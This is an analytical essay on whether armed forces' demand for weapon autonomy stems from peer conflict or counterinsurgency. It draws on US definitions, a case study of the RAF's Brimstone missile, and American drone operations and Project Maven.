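# Whether demand for military autonomy comes from peer conflict or counterinsurgency

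## What counts as demand for autonomy, and why a kind of war might create it

Military autonomy is the capacity of a weapon or other military machine to carry out a task without a person directing it. Sensors take in the surroundings, and software turns their readings into an action. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey of such machines for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found autonomy in steering, navigation and intelligence work. They also found it in weapons, most of them defensive, that can find and attack targets by themselves. Since 2013 governments have discussed these weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional arms.

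Much of that debate concerns whether such weapons are acceptable. Why armed forces want them is a separate question, with two rival answers. One is that demand comes from war between states, where the enemy can jam radios and shoot down aircraft, so a machine has to finish its task without its operator. The other is that it comes from long campaigns against insurgents and terrorists, where armies gathered more surveillance data than their staffs could analyze and wanted machines to take risks in place of soldiers. The answer matters for regulation because a limit that barely hinders an army in one kind of war may be unacceptable to it in the other.

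### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

People use "autonomous targeting" to mean either a weapon that picks out and attacks a target with no further human action, or a decision-support system, which is a program that sorts intelligence and proposes targets but formally leaves the attack decision to people. Decision-support systems date back to at least the late 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE began using radar reports to generate tracks of possible attackers. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the network then showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators gave the order to engage.

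Under the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only an individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to count as a specific group.

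Drones built to survive jamming (the drowning out of the radio or satellite signals on which a drone or its operator depends) can fall on either side of this line, even though they could share an airframe, a camera and most of their code. If the pilot marks a truck on a screen and the software tracks it and steers to impact after the link has gone, which is called terminal guidance, the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. If a force instead launches the drone towards a stretch of front with instructions to look for Russian tanks, the weapon is autonomous because nobody selected the particular tank it hits. Michael Horowitz, whose office in the Pentagon rewrote the directive, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that engineers can now build such a munition.

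Radar-seeking weapons differ in the same way. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both attack air-defence sites, but Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* distinguishes them by how they search for targets. It groups HARM with homing missiles, which people direct at a target and which have only a short flight in which to find it. Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until a target is found and then dives into it. It can stay up for as long as nine hours, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank, and can attack without supervision. It can also attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch, which an operator cannot have selected in advance.

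The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that only lists names or coordinates. If an officer accepts a name from the list and a pilot fires a guided missile at that target, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon used against a target that a person selected, even if the person added little to the computer's suggestion. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande regard this as a serious gap. Their CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*, written after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive, proposes to count software that directs munitions as a weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Bondar and Mande are right that the choice of target can move into the software.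 But there is reason to separate targeting software from autonomous weapons when asking about demand, because a force can want a great deal of help finding targets without wanting a weapon that picks its own.

### Peer conflict and counterinsurgency

Peer conflict is war between forces that can contest each other's airspace and radio links, so neither can count on its aircraft surviving or its signals getting through. The two sides need not be equally strong. Counterinsurgency is a campaign against irregular fighters who live among civilians. Here it includes counterterrorism strikes, which also require telling fighters from civilians.

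Real wars often mix peer conflict and counterinsurgency. The Houthis in Yemen are an irregular movement, yet they fired missiles at American warships in the Red Sea, and the ships' crews had to respond as they would to a hostile navy. States at war with each other also fight through towns full of civilians. Demand for autonomy therefore depends less on the type of war than on whether the radio works, how many seconds a crew has to act, and who is near the target.

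### Causes on the peer side

The most obvious way a war might create demand for autonomy is by disrupting the radio link. A remotely piloted drone depends on that link to fly, navigate, identify a target and fire. Jamming can cut it, and Bondar and Mande point out that terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can too. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" for American forces, partly because those forces might have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise links their expected value to places where communications are degraded or denied.

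How much autonomy a weapon needs after losing its link depends on when the link fails. If the pilot sees the target before losing the video feed, terminal guidance is enough, and a person has chosen the target. If the link fails before any target comes into view, the force has to call off the attack, find another way to carry the signal, or let the weapon select the target. Jamming therefore creates strong demand for semi-autonomous weapons and weaker, conditional demand for autonomous ones. The demand for autonomous weapons grows with the distance a weapon has to cover out of contact.

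Attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are an older cause of demand for autonomy. The US Navy has deployed Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships at close range, since 1980. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track and engage. Crews have used the gun against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most weapons able to engage by themselves were defensive systems like this, and that armed forces meant them to fire alone only when people would have no time to respond. The US Department of Defense exempts from its extra senior review supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks," provided they target objects rather than people. Cheap drones have made saturation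 attacks easier. By Bondar and Mande's figures, Russia sent roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, about 170 a day.

A shortage of people also creates demand for autonomy. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single strike by one first-person-view drone, a small craft flown through its camera: a pilot, someone watching sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander to make the decision. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a force cannot add crews at that rate, so it wants software that lets one person handle several aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a US Air Force study which found that such a change could cut personnel by half or more. Here, too, the demand starts some way short of autonomous weapons, with drones that fly themselves and avoid each other. It moves closer as each person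 supervises more drones, since someone supervising thirty can become a bottleneck if each strike needs approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen also note that operators who have to split their attention monitor a reliable system less carefully, so human approval may become less careful before anyone decides to remove it.

### Causes on the counterinsurgency side

An air force fighting insurgents can often keep a drone overhead for days. Boulanin and Verbruggen report one estimate that a single continuous surveillance patrol needs ten pilots, ten sensor operators, ten mission controllers and another 80 people, nearly three-quarters of the total, to manage and process the data. Reducing that workload requires software that watches the footage and flags what an analyst should look at. This is decision support, and it doesn't require a weapon that attacks by itself.

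A second possible cause is that commanders run out of targets they know about. Tanks, ships and radars can be recognized by their shape or emissions. An insurgent looks like everyone else and is a target because of what he does and whom he works for. A force with plenty of aircraft and precise munitions may therefore be limited by how many insurgents it can identify, and a program that infers membership of an armed group from phone records, movements or contacts could give it more targets. This mechanism is plausible, but so far it is only a hypothesis about motive. The same program would also appeal to a commander who had enough targets but wanted them sooner, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

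The third reason is soldiers' safety. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the Pentagon's interest in autonomy grew during the 2000s and early 2010s, mainly because it was using more robots, in the air and on the ground, in Iraq and Afghanistan. They mention swarms of small drones that could explore buildings and locate fighters before troops go in. But a remote-controlled robot already keeps its operator out of the blast, and remote control works where the enemy cannot jam it, so protecting soldiers does not always require autonomy. Safety also matters in wars against well-armed states. After Iran brought down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft, according to Bondar and Mande, who use the episode to argue for sending machines forward in such wars.

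Civilians, by contrast, reduce the demand for autonomy. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) links the number and variety of civilians on the ground to reports that many loitering munitions need an operator to approve each strike. The campaign group wants tighter limits, but Horowitz, a former official who wants wider use of autonomy, reaches much the same conclusion. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how autonomous weapons could work. He writes that judging whether an individual human is a combatant is far harder for software than recognising ships or aircraft. In counterinsurgency, the link to the operator also usually holds and there is often time to look twice. Commanders can therefore keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens, without giving up much. This lets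 them satisfy their rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when, against whom and with what checks it may fire.

Demand for autonomy varies between armies. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the view that a state or armed group with little regard for international law or bystanders would be readier to let weapons run unsupervised. They also point out that an enemy with modern forces will use decoys, false signals and cyberattacks against the software. In 2017 they judged unsupervised autonomy safe only in predictable settings without such an adversary, such as an air attack on predetermined targets in the territory of a technologically inferior force. Peer war therefore gives armies the strongest reason to want autonomous weapons, but it also makes those weapons hardest to trust. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, but the incentive to fool it has also grown.

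### What counts as evidence

Official strategies and requirement documents show what an armed force is prepared to ask for in public. Boulanin and Verbruggen's list of missions from a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, includes strikes only in defended areas that an enemy tries to close to American forces. This favours the peer explanation, but the Pentagon had by then announced a strategy to keep its lead over Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, so officials had good reason to describe autonomy in those terms. Ten years earlier, American forces were using robots in a counterinsurgency in Iraq. Public documents can also leave out demand. Of the eleven arms-producing countries whose strategies Boulanin and Verbruggen read, only the United States called autonomy central, although Israel was known to treat it as a major part of its defence strategy. Some demand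 may not come from any particular war, since in their account America's declared interest seems to have prompted reactions in Russia and China.

Budgets are harder to fake, but they reflect what a military hopes to get. Between 2003 and 2009 the United States put $20 billion into Future Combat Systems, a plan to link crewed vehicles with air and ground robots, then cancelled it over rising costs. Orders show that a buyer wanted a product enough to pay for it, but not which feature the buyer wanted. A weapon may also end up in a different war from the one it was designed for. Britain's Brimstone missile began as a requirement for a weapon against Soviet tanks and was later used in Afghanistan.

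Outsiders also cannot count autonomous weapons by looking for official approvals. Under the American directive, such a weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, but several categories are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. An exemption added in 2023 covers supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption had made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

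The scarcity of autonomous weapons is some evidence that demand for them has not always been strong. Writing for Just Security in 2014, Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, asked where these weapons were if they were so valuable. Harpy was then the only one in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found, while many countries had built automatic protection for their vehicles. Weak demand would explain this, but so would reluctance to make weapons autonomous. The United States worked on an autonomous loitering munition called LOCAAS from 1990 and cancelled it in 2007, reportedly in part because it was to operate with full autonomy.

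A weapon's use in combat seldom shows whether there is demand for autonomy, because the same weapon may have one mode in which it attacks alone and another in which it waits for approval. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers the technical details, development history and use of 24 loitering munitions. A catalogue entry can show that a weapon is able to act alone, but showing that it did so in a particular strike takes separate evidence. When Azerbaijan attacked Armenian positions with the Israeli Harop in 2016, its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop. Specialists' statements about current weapons can also be hard to reconcile. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, but a few pages later they write that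 Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy, so a claim that an army has used an autonomous weapon is hard to assess until its author says which meaning they intend.

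## A British missile built for Soviet tanks and changed for Afghanistan

Brimstone, a 50-kilogram British anti-tank missile carried by fast jets, allows a nearly controlled comparison between peer conflict and counterinsurgency because the same air force used it in both. The Royal Air Force (RAF) ordered it to destroy Soviet tank columns, paid to change it for Iraq and Afghanistan, and later fired it at the Libyan state's army.

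### A missile for pilots who could not linger

The requirement for Brimstone dates from 1981. According to Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, RAF analysts expected the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to outnumber NATO heavily in a war too short for Britain to train new crews or receive new aircraft. Each jet therefore had to survive its attack and fly again. Existing weapons made that difficult. A pilot had to drop the RAF's BL755 cluster bomb close to the tanks and the guns protecting them. A laser-guided missile such as the American Hellfire, from which engineers derived Brimstone, needed someone to hold a laser beam on the tank until impact. The RAF wanted a fire-and-forget missile, which needs no guidance from its crew after launch, so the pilot could release it and turn away.

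Britain stopped funding the project in 1990, as the Cold War ended, and started again in 1992, after Iraqi air defences had shot down British Tornado jets in the Gulf War. The reissued requirement was for a completely autonomous weapon that worked day and night in all weathers. The Ministry of Defence chose Brimstone from five proposals in 1996. Think Defence attributes the choice to the survival of aircraft and crews, since the rival designs could also destroy armour, but not from the same distances and heights. The demand for autonomy outlasted the Soviet Union because it came from the threat of air defences, which other states also had.

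The RAF also wanted each flight to destroy more targets. In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, Mulholland (2006), a squadron weapons leader, listed low crew workload, autonomy and several kills per pass among the requirements. He quoted Air Chief Marshal Jock Stirrup as saying that destroying one Soviet tank would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers, whereas a single aircraft with Brimstone could destroy a dozen tanks.

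### How the missile finds a tank

Before launch the crew enter the target's position and the distances at which the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. The missile flies to the area using its own navigation system, then scans the ground with a radar whose very short waves produce a detailed picture. Software compares each object in the picture with stored signatures of military vehicles. If nothing matches, the missile keeps searching until it reaches its limit and destroys itself. Because the search begins only at a set point, the missile can pass safely over friendly troops on the way.

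The crew can also divide targets among several missiles. Against a column they release three or six, and the order of release determines which vehicle each missile attacks, counting down the line. Against scattered vehicles they can release up to twelve, each searching its own area. Mulholland reported that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's trials on test ranges.

Whether this makes Brimstone an autonomous weapon depends partly on the definition. Marsh (2014) argues in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that the missile crosses the threshold set by campaigners against such weapons, and quotes an RAF publication that called it "fully autonomous". The Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand "higher level intent and direction", which Brimstone does not. The ministry's doctrine said only that the missile "probably"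 achieved a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments.

By the American test, whether Brimstone is autonomous depends on how the crew use it for each shot. It is autonomous if they send it to look for any tank in an area, and semi-autonomous if they release a salvo at one column they have already found. Brimstone also has a direct mode, in which the pilot selects a vehicle through an onboard sight before launch.

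### Why it stayed on the ground in Afghanistan

Brimstone entered service in March 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents. According to a 2012 article on Defense Media Network, a defence news site, the rules of engagement made the missile unusable because they required a person to watch each attack until impact. The article explains that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

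This seems to conflict with the RAF publication that Marsh quotes, which states that the missile automatically rejects cars and buses, though both can be true. A seeker programmed to find tanks rejects buses, but it also rejects pickups, so it would have found very little to attack in Afghanistan. To make the missile useful there, the RAF would have had to add pickups to its valid targets, and the software could not then have reliably excluded buses.

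British officials described the problem more mildly. FlightGlobal (2008) quoted the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, as saying a new seeker would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment." The ministry spoke of making existing weapons suit their environment. Neither mentioned rules of engagement in these remarks, and Marsh's account of the rules is not independent of the Defense Media Network article because it relies on it. But FlightGlobal reported at the time that the missile's fire-and-forget method had troubled planners and that the new seeker would add a "man-in-the-loop" to reduce targeting errors and harm to bystanders.

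The RAF made the change through an urgent operational requirement, a British procedure for quickly equipping forces for current operations. Think Defence dates the development contract to 10 August 2007. Torpy's remarks in June 2008 were the first official confirmation, which may be why accounts differ on the year. Engineers added a second seeker that homes in on laser light reflected from the target. This let an aircraft's crew or a soldier on the ground choose the target, mark it with a laser and watch it until the missile hit.

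The new version, called Dual Mode Brimstone, first flew on operations in Iraq in December 2008. According to CSIS, the RAF first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009. Developing the laser version cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original, and converting each missile cost £35,000 to £45,000.

The RAF also wanted a laser so that it could attack buildings and other unarmoured targets. Think Defence writes that British aircraft lacked a small guided weapon for these, since their Maverick missiles carried very large warheads. Radar guidance does not suit many such targets. The *Brimstone Data Sheet* (2017) from MBDA, the missile's maker, recommends laser guidance for static targets that show up faintly or not at all on radar. After the first operational sortie, one of the crew welcomed a weapon that could engage people and buildings as well as fast-moving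 vehicles. The urgent order therefore reflected demand both for human control and for a missile that could hit more kinds of target.

Even so, the timing suggests that the war prompted the change. The manufacturer had offered a laser-guided version in 2000, which would have let a person guide the missile, but the ministry did not take it up. The RAF bought human guidance about seven years later, only after counterinsurgency had shown the need for it.

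### Radar alone in Libya

The conversion left the radar mode in place, and the RAF also kept unconverted missiles. It took both types to Libya in 2011, when NATO attacked Muammar Gaddafi's forces. For the first few months, its crews fired Brimstones one at a time under laser guidance. In July, one of these missiles destroyed a tank sheltering in an alley without damaging the surrounding buildings.

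On 15 September, Tornados attacked a large concentration of armoured vehicles that NATO had located near Sebha, about 640 kilometres south of Tripoli. According to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), they fired some two dozen missiles in a salvo, each guided by radar to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the ministry thought the salvo had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. Think Defence counts 22 missiles, including twelve from one aircraft, and writes that this was the first combat use of the original radar-only version.

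So the RAF had no general objection to self-guidance. In the same campaign, it used a laser for a tank among houses and radar for massed armour. But the salvo is weaker evidence of demand for weapons that choose their own targets, because people had already found the vehicles and the missiles only had to divide them among themselves. Under the American directive, that could count as semi-autonomous. Supply may also have influenced the choice between laser and radar, since at one point in the campaign the RAF had fewer than ten laser-capable Brimstones left.

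### The seeker or the war

One reading of the Afghan episode is that the seeker was too crude. It was designed in the 1990s, and a newer sensor with better software could tell a bus from a pickup. It might even recognize a weapon on the back of a truck. In September 2011, according to CSIS, a Brimstone destroyed a fast-moving pickup in Libya that was carrying a large rocket pod, the sort of feature software could learn to spot. On this reading, the demand for autonomy already existed, but the technology could not yet meet it.

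The missile's later use is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), an article in the trade magazine Unmanned Systems Technology, describes how the RAF used the dual-mode version over Syria and Iraq. The rules of engagement required crews to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, so they guided the missile by laser all the way to impact. The missile could already guide itself, so using that ability would have cost nothing extra. The article attributes the use of laser guidance to fighting insurgents who hid among civilians and used any mistake for propaganda. It also predicts pressure to hand the decision to AI once AI decides better and faster than people do.

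Better AI would solve only part of the problem. A good enough seeker can distinguish a bus from a pickup, but an insurgent's pickup may look exactly like a farmer's, and a few seconds of seeker data cannot show what the driver has been doing.

Autonomy was also less useful in Afghanistan. The RAF had wanted it so that pilots could escape Soviet air defences, and the insurgents had nothing comparable. A jet could usually stay nearby while someone held the laser on the target, so obeying the rules added little risk. Over Germany in the 1980s, the same rules would have led to the loss of aircraft and crews. The lower risk in Afghanistan would have reduced demand for a self-targeting missile there even if its seeker had worked perfectly.

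Brimstone therefore supports the claim that counterinsurgency lowers demand for weapons that choose their own targets, although one missile is not enough evidence to tell how much difference a better seeker would have made. The RAF took back the choice of target but still relied on the missile's automation to hit it. The dual-mode version can use its laser and radar seekers together, so the radar helps it follow a fast vehicle that is hard to keep under a laser beam.

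### What is known about Ukraine

Ukraine has had Brimstone since spring 2022 and faces the kind of armoured force the missile was designed to fight, but there is much less evidence about how Ukrainian crews have used it. A May 2022 video showed one being launched from a truck, but The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine* noted that the circumstances were unclear and that the launch might have been a training exercise.

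Justin Bronk, an air power analyst quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, says that the first version, which experts believe Britain supplied to Ukraine, can find and destroy vehicles in a grid assigned by its operators. He does not cite a particular strike in which it did so. The first version has no laser seeker, so any that Ukraine fired must have homed by radar, but the crew could have either seen the vehicle before firing or sent the missile to look for one.

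The deliveries are poor evidence of demand for autonomy, since Ukraine was taking what Britain could give it. Later in 2022 Britain sent Brimstone 2, which has both seekers. Business Insider's *The UK is sending Ukraine a newer, longer-range missile* (2022) suggests that self-guided missiles suited the desperate defence of the first months, while human guidance suited later fighting in towns and villages. This is an inference, but it matches the RAF's choices in Libya, where whether buildings and civilians were nearby seems to have mattered more than whether the enemy was a state.

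### Later versions

Brimstone never lost its ability to guide itself. Hughes reports in *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade* that the newest generation, Brimstone 3, keeps the combined radar and laser seeker. Britain committed £400 million to it in 2018 and another £197 million for software in 2020. MBDA's 2017 data sheet advertised an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and listed fire-and-forget as "also available". Its *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) still lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes.

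MBDA has developed uses that depend more on the radar mode. In a 2013 trial, a single button press launched several Brimstones that found and destroyed three small boats inside a set area without damaging neutral vessels nearby. Hughes's *MBDA unveils surface-launched Brimstone platform concepts* describes the company's 2019 proposal for ground vehicles that would fire salvos at armour, including one with twelve missiles. Poland signed a contract for a Brimstone tank destroyer in 2022 but appears to have dropped the project in 2025. These uses are closer to the missile's original purpose than anything the RAF did with it in Afghanistan, but so far MBDA has shown more interest in them than buyers have.

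In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence confirmed clearances for using Brimstone 3 on Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted drone. Shephard Media's *Brimstone planned for Protector UAS* had earlier reported that the missile would let the drone's operators guide it after launch or use an autonomous mode. Jamming could interrupt a laser-guided attack by Protector, but a missile already searching with its own radar could continue.

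## American counterterrorism drones and Project Maven

While the RAF was paying to give people control of Brimstone's attacks, American forces in the same wars were using armed drones whose crews had always had that control. The MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper are propeller-driven aircraft that carry cameras and laser-guided missiles such as Hellfire, and can stay over one place for most of a day. They produced so much video that the Pentagon started an AI program, Project Maven, to help look through it.

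### How a drone patrol worked

The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. According to StrategyPage (2009), a military news site, a patrol required three or four Predators and two ground stations. A crew at an overseas base handled take-off and landing, and crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission in shifts over a satellite link.

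A patrol began with an order from a combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces in a region. Clausen explains in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that the order passed down the chain of command to a squadron, which also received the rules of engagement. An analyst briefed the crew on the terrain, the armed groups in the area and possible targets. The crew consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator who controlled the camera and a mission intelligence coordinator. They might watch a house or a car for hours before a strike, and they could fire only with clearance from a commander or from a controller working with troops on the ground. The sensor operator then guided the missile with a laser.

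Counts of the people needed for one drone patrol differ because they include different jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol. In a caption to Clausen's article, the Air Force put the number at nearly 200. Analysts could make up more than half the total. For a patrol by the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, the Air Force counted about 160 imagery analysts among 260 people.

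Commanders wanted far more drone patrols than the Air Force had planned. In June 2007 it was flying ten a day in the region that includes Iraq and Afghanistan, and it planned to reach twelve by 2010. By December 2009 it was flying 39, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*. General Larry Spencer, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, admitted in remarks reported by the same magazine that it had later flown 65 with resources for 55. It borrowed pilots from other aircraft to do so.

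### Why people kept firing the missiles

American counterterrorism drone flights created little demand for a drone that could fire by itself. The Taliban and Islamic State had almost no way to jam a Reaper's satellite link or hit the aircraft at its usual altitude, so its crew could expect to stay in contact until the missile landed.

Automating the decision to fire would also have saved very little work. It would have cut seconds from an attack that had taken hours to prepare, and the Air Force would still have needed people to fly the aircraft and study the video. In exchange, it would have had to trust software to tell fighters from civilians.

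The crews also did not need protecting. Officials quoted by DVIDS, the US military's news service, said that flying missions from the United States exposed fewer Americans to the enemy and let the Air Force commit 85 percent of its Predators to combat.

According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2008), shortages of crews and satellite capacity kept the number of Predators and Reapers in the air to about 30. The site also favored letting software do more of the flying, as it already did when Global Hawks crossed oceans, but to reduce human error. A drone that analyzed its own video would have needed less satellite capacity. But the Air Force was flying more than 30 patrols by the end of 2009, so it could apparently solve the shortages with more crews and equipment.

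### More video than analysts could watch

The growing fleet strained the Air Force's capacity to analyze video. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the service had a handful of aircraft there that could send back video. By 2012 it had hundreds, according to a study that year by RAND, a research organization that advises the Air Force. Video took up the largest share of the service's analysis resources, and the researchers warned that it could overwhelm the analysts.

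The Air Force was collecting more than a thousand hours of video a day around this time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Insatiable Desire for ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The number of patrols was also becoming a poor measure of the workload. A Predator or Reaper had normally sent back one stream of video, but a new set of wide-area cameras, Gorgon Stare, would let one aircraft send ten, and eventually up to 65, as the magazine's *The Reaper Harvest* explained.

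RAND's researchers first suggested changing how the work was organized. They studied security-camera control rooms and reality television production, where staff also have to follow many live video feeds at once, and recommended that analysts work in a similar control room with a shared display. The next year, *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard et al., 2013) urged the Air Force to use software that would direct analysts to the important frames.

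Four years later the problem was no smaller. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody looked at most of what the sensors collected. Some of the data was very useful. After a roadside bomb exploded in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had gone. But analysts did most of the work by hand, counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

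### The memo that created Maven

On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the new team to begin by fielding technology to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. The software would detect and classify objects and alert analysts. If this succeeded, the team would move on to other kinds of intelligence. Work did not mention weapons or targeting.

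Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, whom Work put in charge, described the workload in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*. About 95 percent of the video shot by American drones and aircraft came from the campaign in Iraq and Syria. Teams of three analysts watched it, and about 60 percent of it was useless because it was shot while the aircraft was flying to or from the place of interest. Shanahan said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks and that hiring more of them was "the last thing" the Pentagon wanted to do.

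The team began with 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

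Allen writes that people labelled more than 150,000 images to train the first algorithms, which reached analysts in early December 2017, just over six months after the project began. Shanahan had told OTH, a military journal, that special operations units in Africa would receive the algorithms first. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, that they arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December.

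### Work's worry about China

Maven's first enemy, video and list of objects all came from counterterrorism, but Work was thinking about war with China. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed him for a book on the project, told The Wire China he was worried that China had spent ten years studying the weak points in the American way of fighting. Work thought nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had kept the United States ahead, and that AI and autonomy would have to do so next.

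He saw AI as a step toward two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" meant a digital system that found targets and acted as mission control, and "autonomy on the move" meant AI aboard drones and weapons. According to Manson, the project started in the Middle East because American forces were fighting there and their drones supplied the data. Allen attributes the choice to outside experts, who had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, in which mistakes would not cost lives.

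There is evidence from 2017 that concern about peer competitors helped motivate Project Maven, which matters because later accounts can make a project sound more far-sighted than it was. Work began his memo with the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", a phrase that describes Islamic State poorly. Shanahan told OTH that China was investing billions of dollars in AI and that the United States would "be offset", or lose its military edge, if it did not act.

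Shanahan also said Maven had been the name of an existing project on overhead imagery, run with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. Government Executive mentioned an earlier effort, already more than a year old, to find mobile missile launchers like North Korea's in satellite images. If the two were the same project, Maven took its name from a search for a state's weapons.

The need to prepare for China does not seem to have driven demand throughout the armed forces, though. Manson says the team had "enormous difficulty" persuading the command responsible for the Pacific to use AI, although contractors and rival programs may have been part of the reason. Worry about China had helped create Maven, but the war against Islamic State had shaped what its software could recognize, so it was also a poor fit for the region. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert could recognize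 almost nothing against the green background of the Philippines, and their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. The team began collecting large numbers of images of Chinese ships only in 2023.

### From spotting objects to finding targets

Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the start to use AI for targeting. She told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. But Shanahan publicly listed targeting among the possible uses of AI in May 2017, and in November he told OTH that attaching map positions to objects on an analyst's screen would allow for it.

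Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. Google had been expected to build it but chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested, so Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The result was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data.

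Object detection could lead directly to an attack. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. Shabibi reports that the strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had found a vehicle, as designed, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside.

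Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived. This is weak evidence about the software's effect, because the American campaign there was changing in other ways and outsiders do not know which strikes used Maven.

American forces began using Maven for targeting on a larger scale in a war between states, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff in Europe used it to find Russian forces and passed what they found to the Ukrainians. At first the algorithms had trouble with snow and could not recognize tanks, so the Americans had contractors retrain them on satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Manson says detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent but began to recover after the retraining.

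Maven then returned to the Middle East. On 2 February 2024 American aircraft attacked Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes. According to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, the algorithms had also located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, some of which American forces destroyed.

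Moore said that people checked each step and that the software neither verified targets nor launched weapons. In exercises, a program that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon had "frequently" done worse than people. The enemies in Iraq, Syria and Yemen were irregular forces, but they had launchers and boats that software could learn to recognize. Computer vision was far better suited to recognizing such equipment than to identifying members of an armed group by sight.

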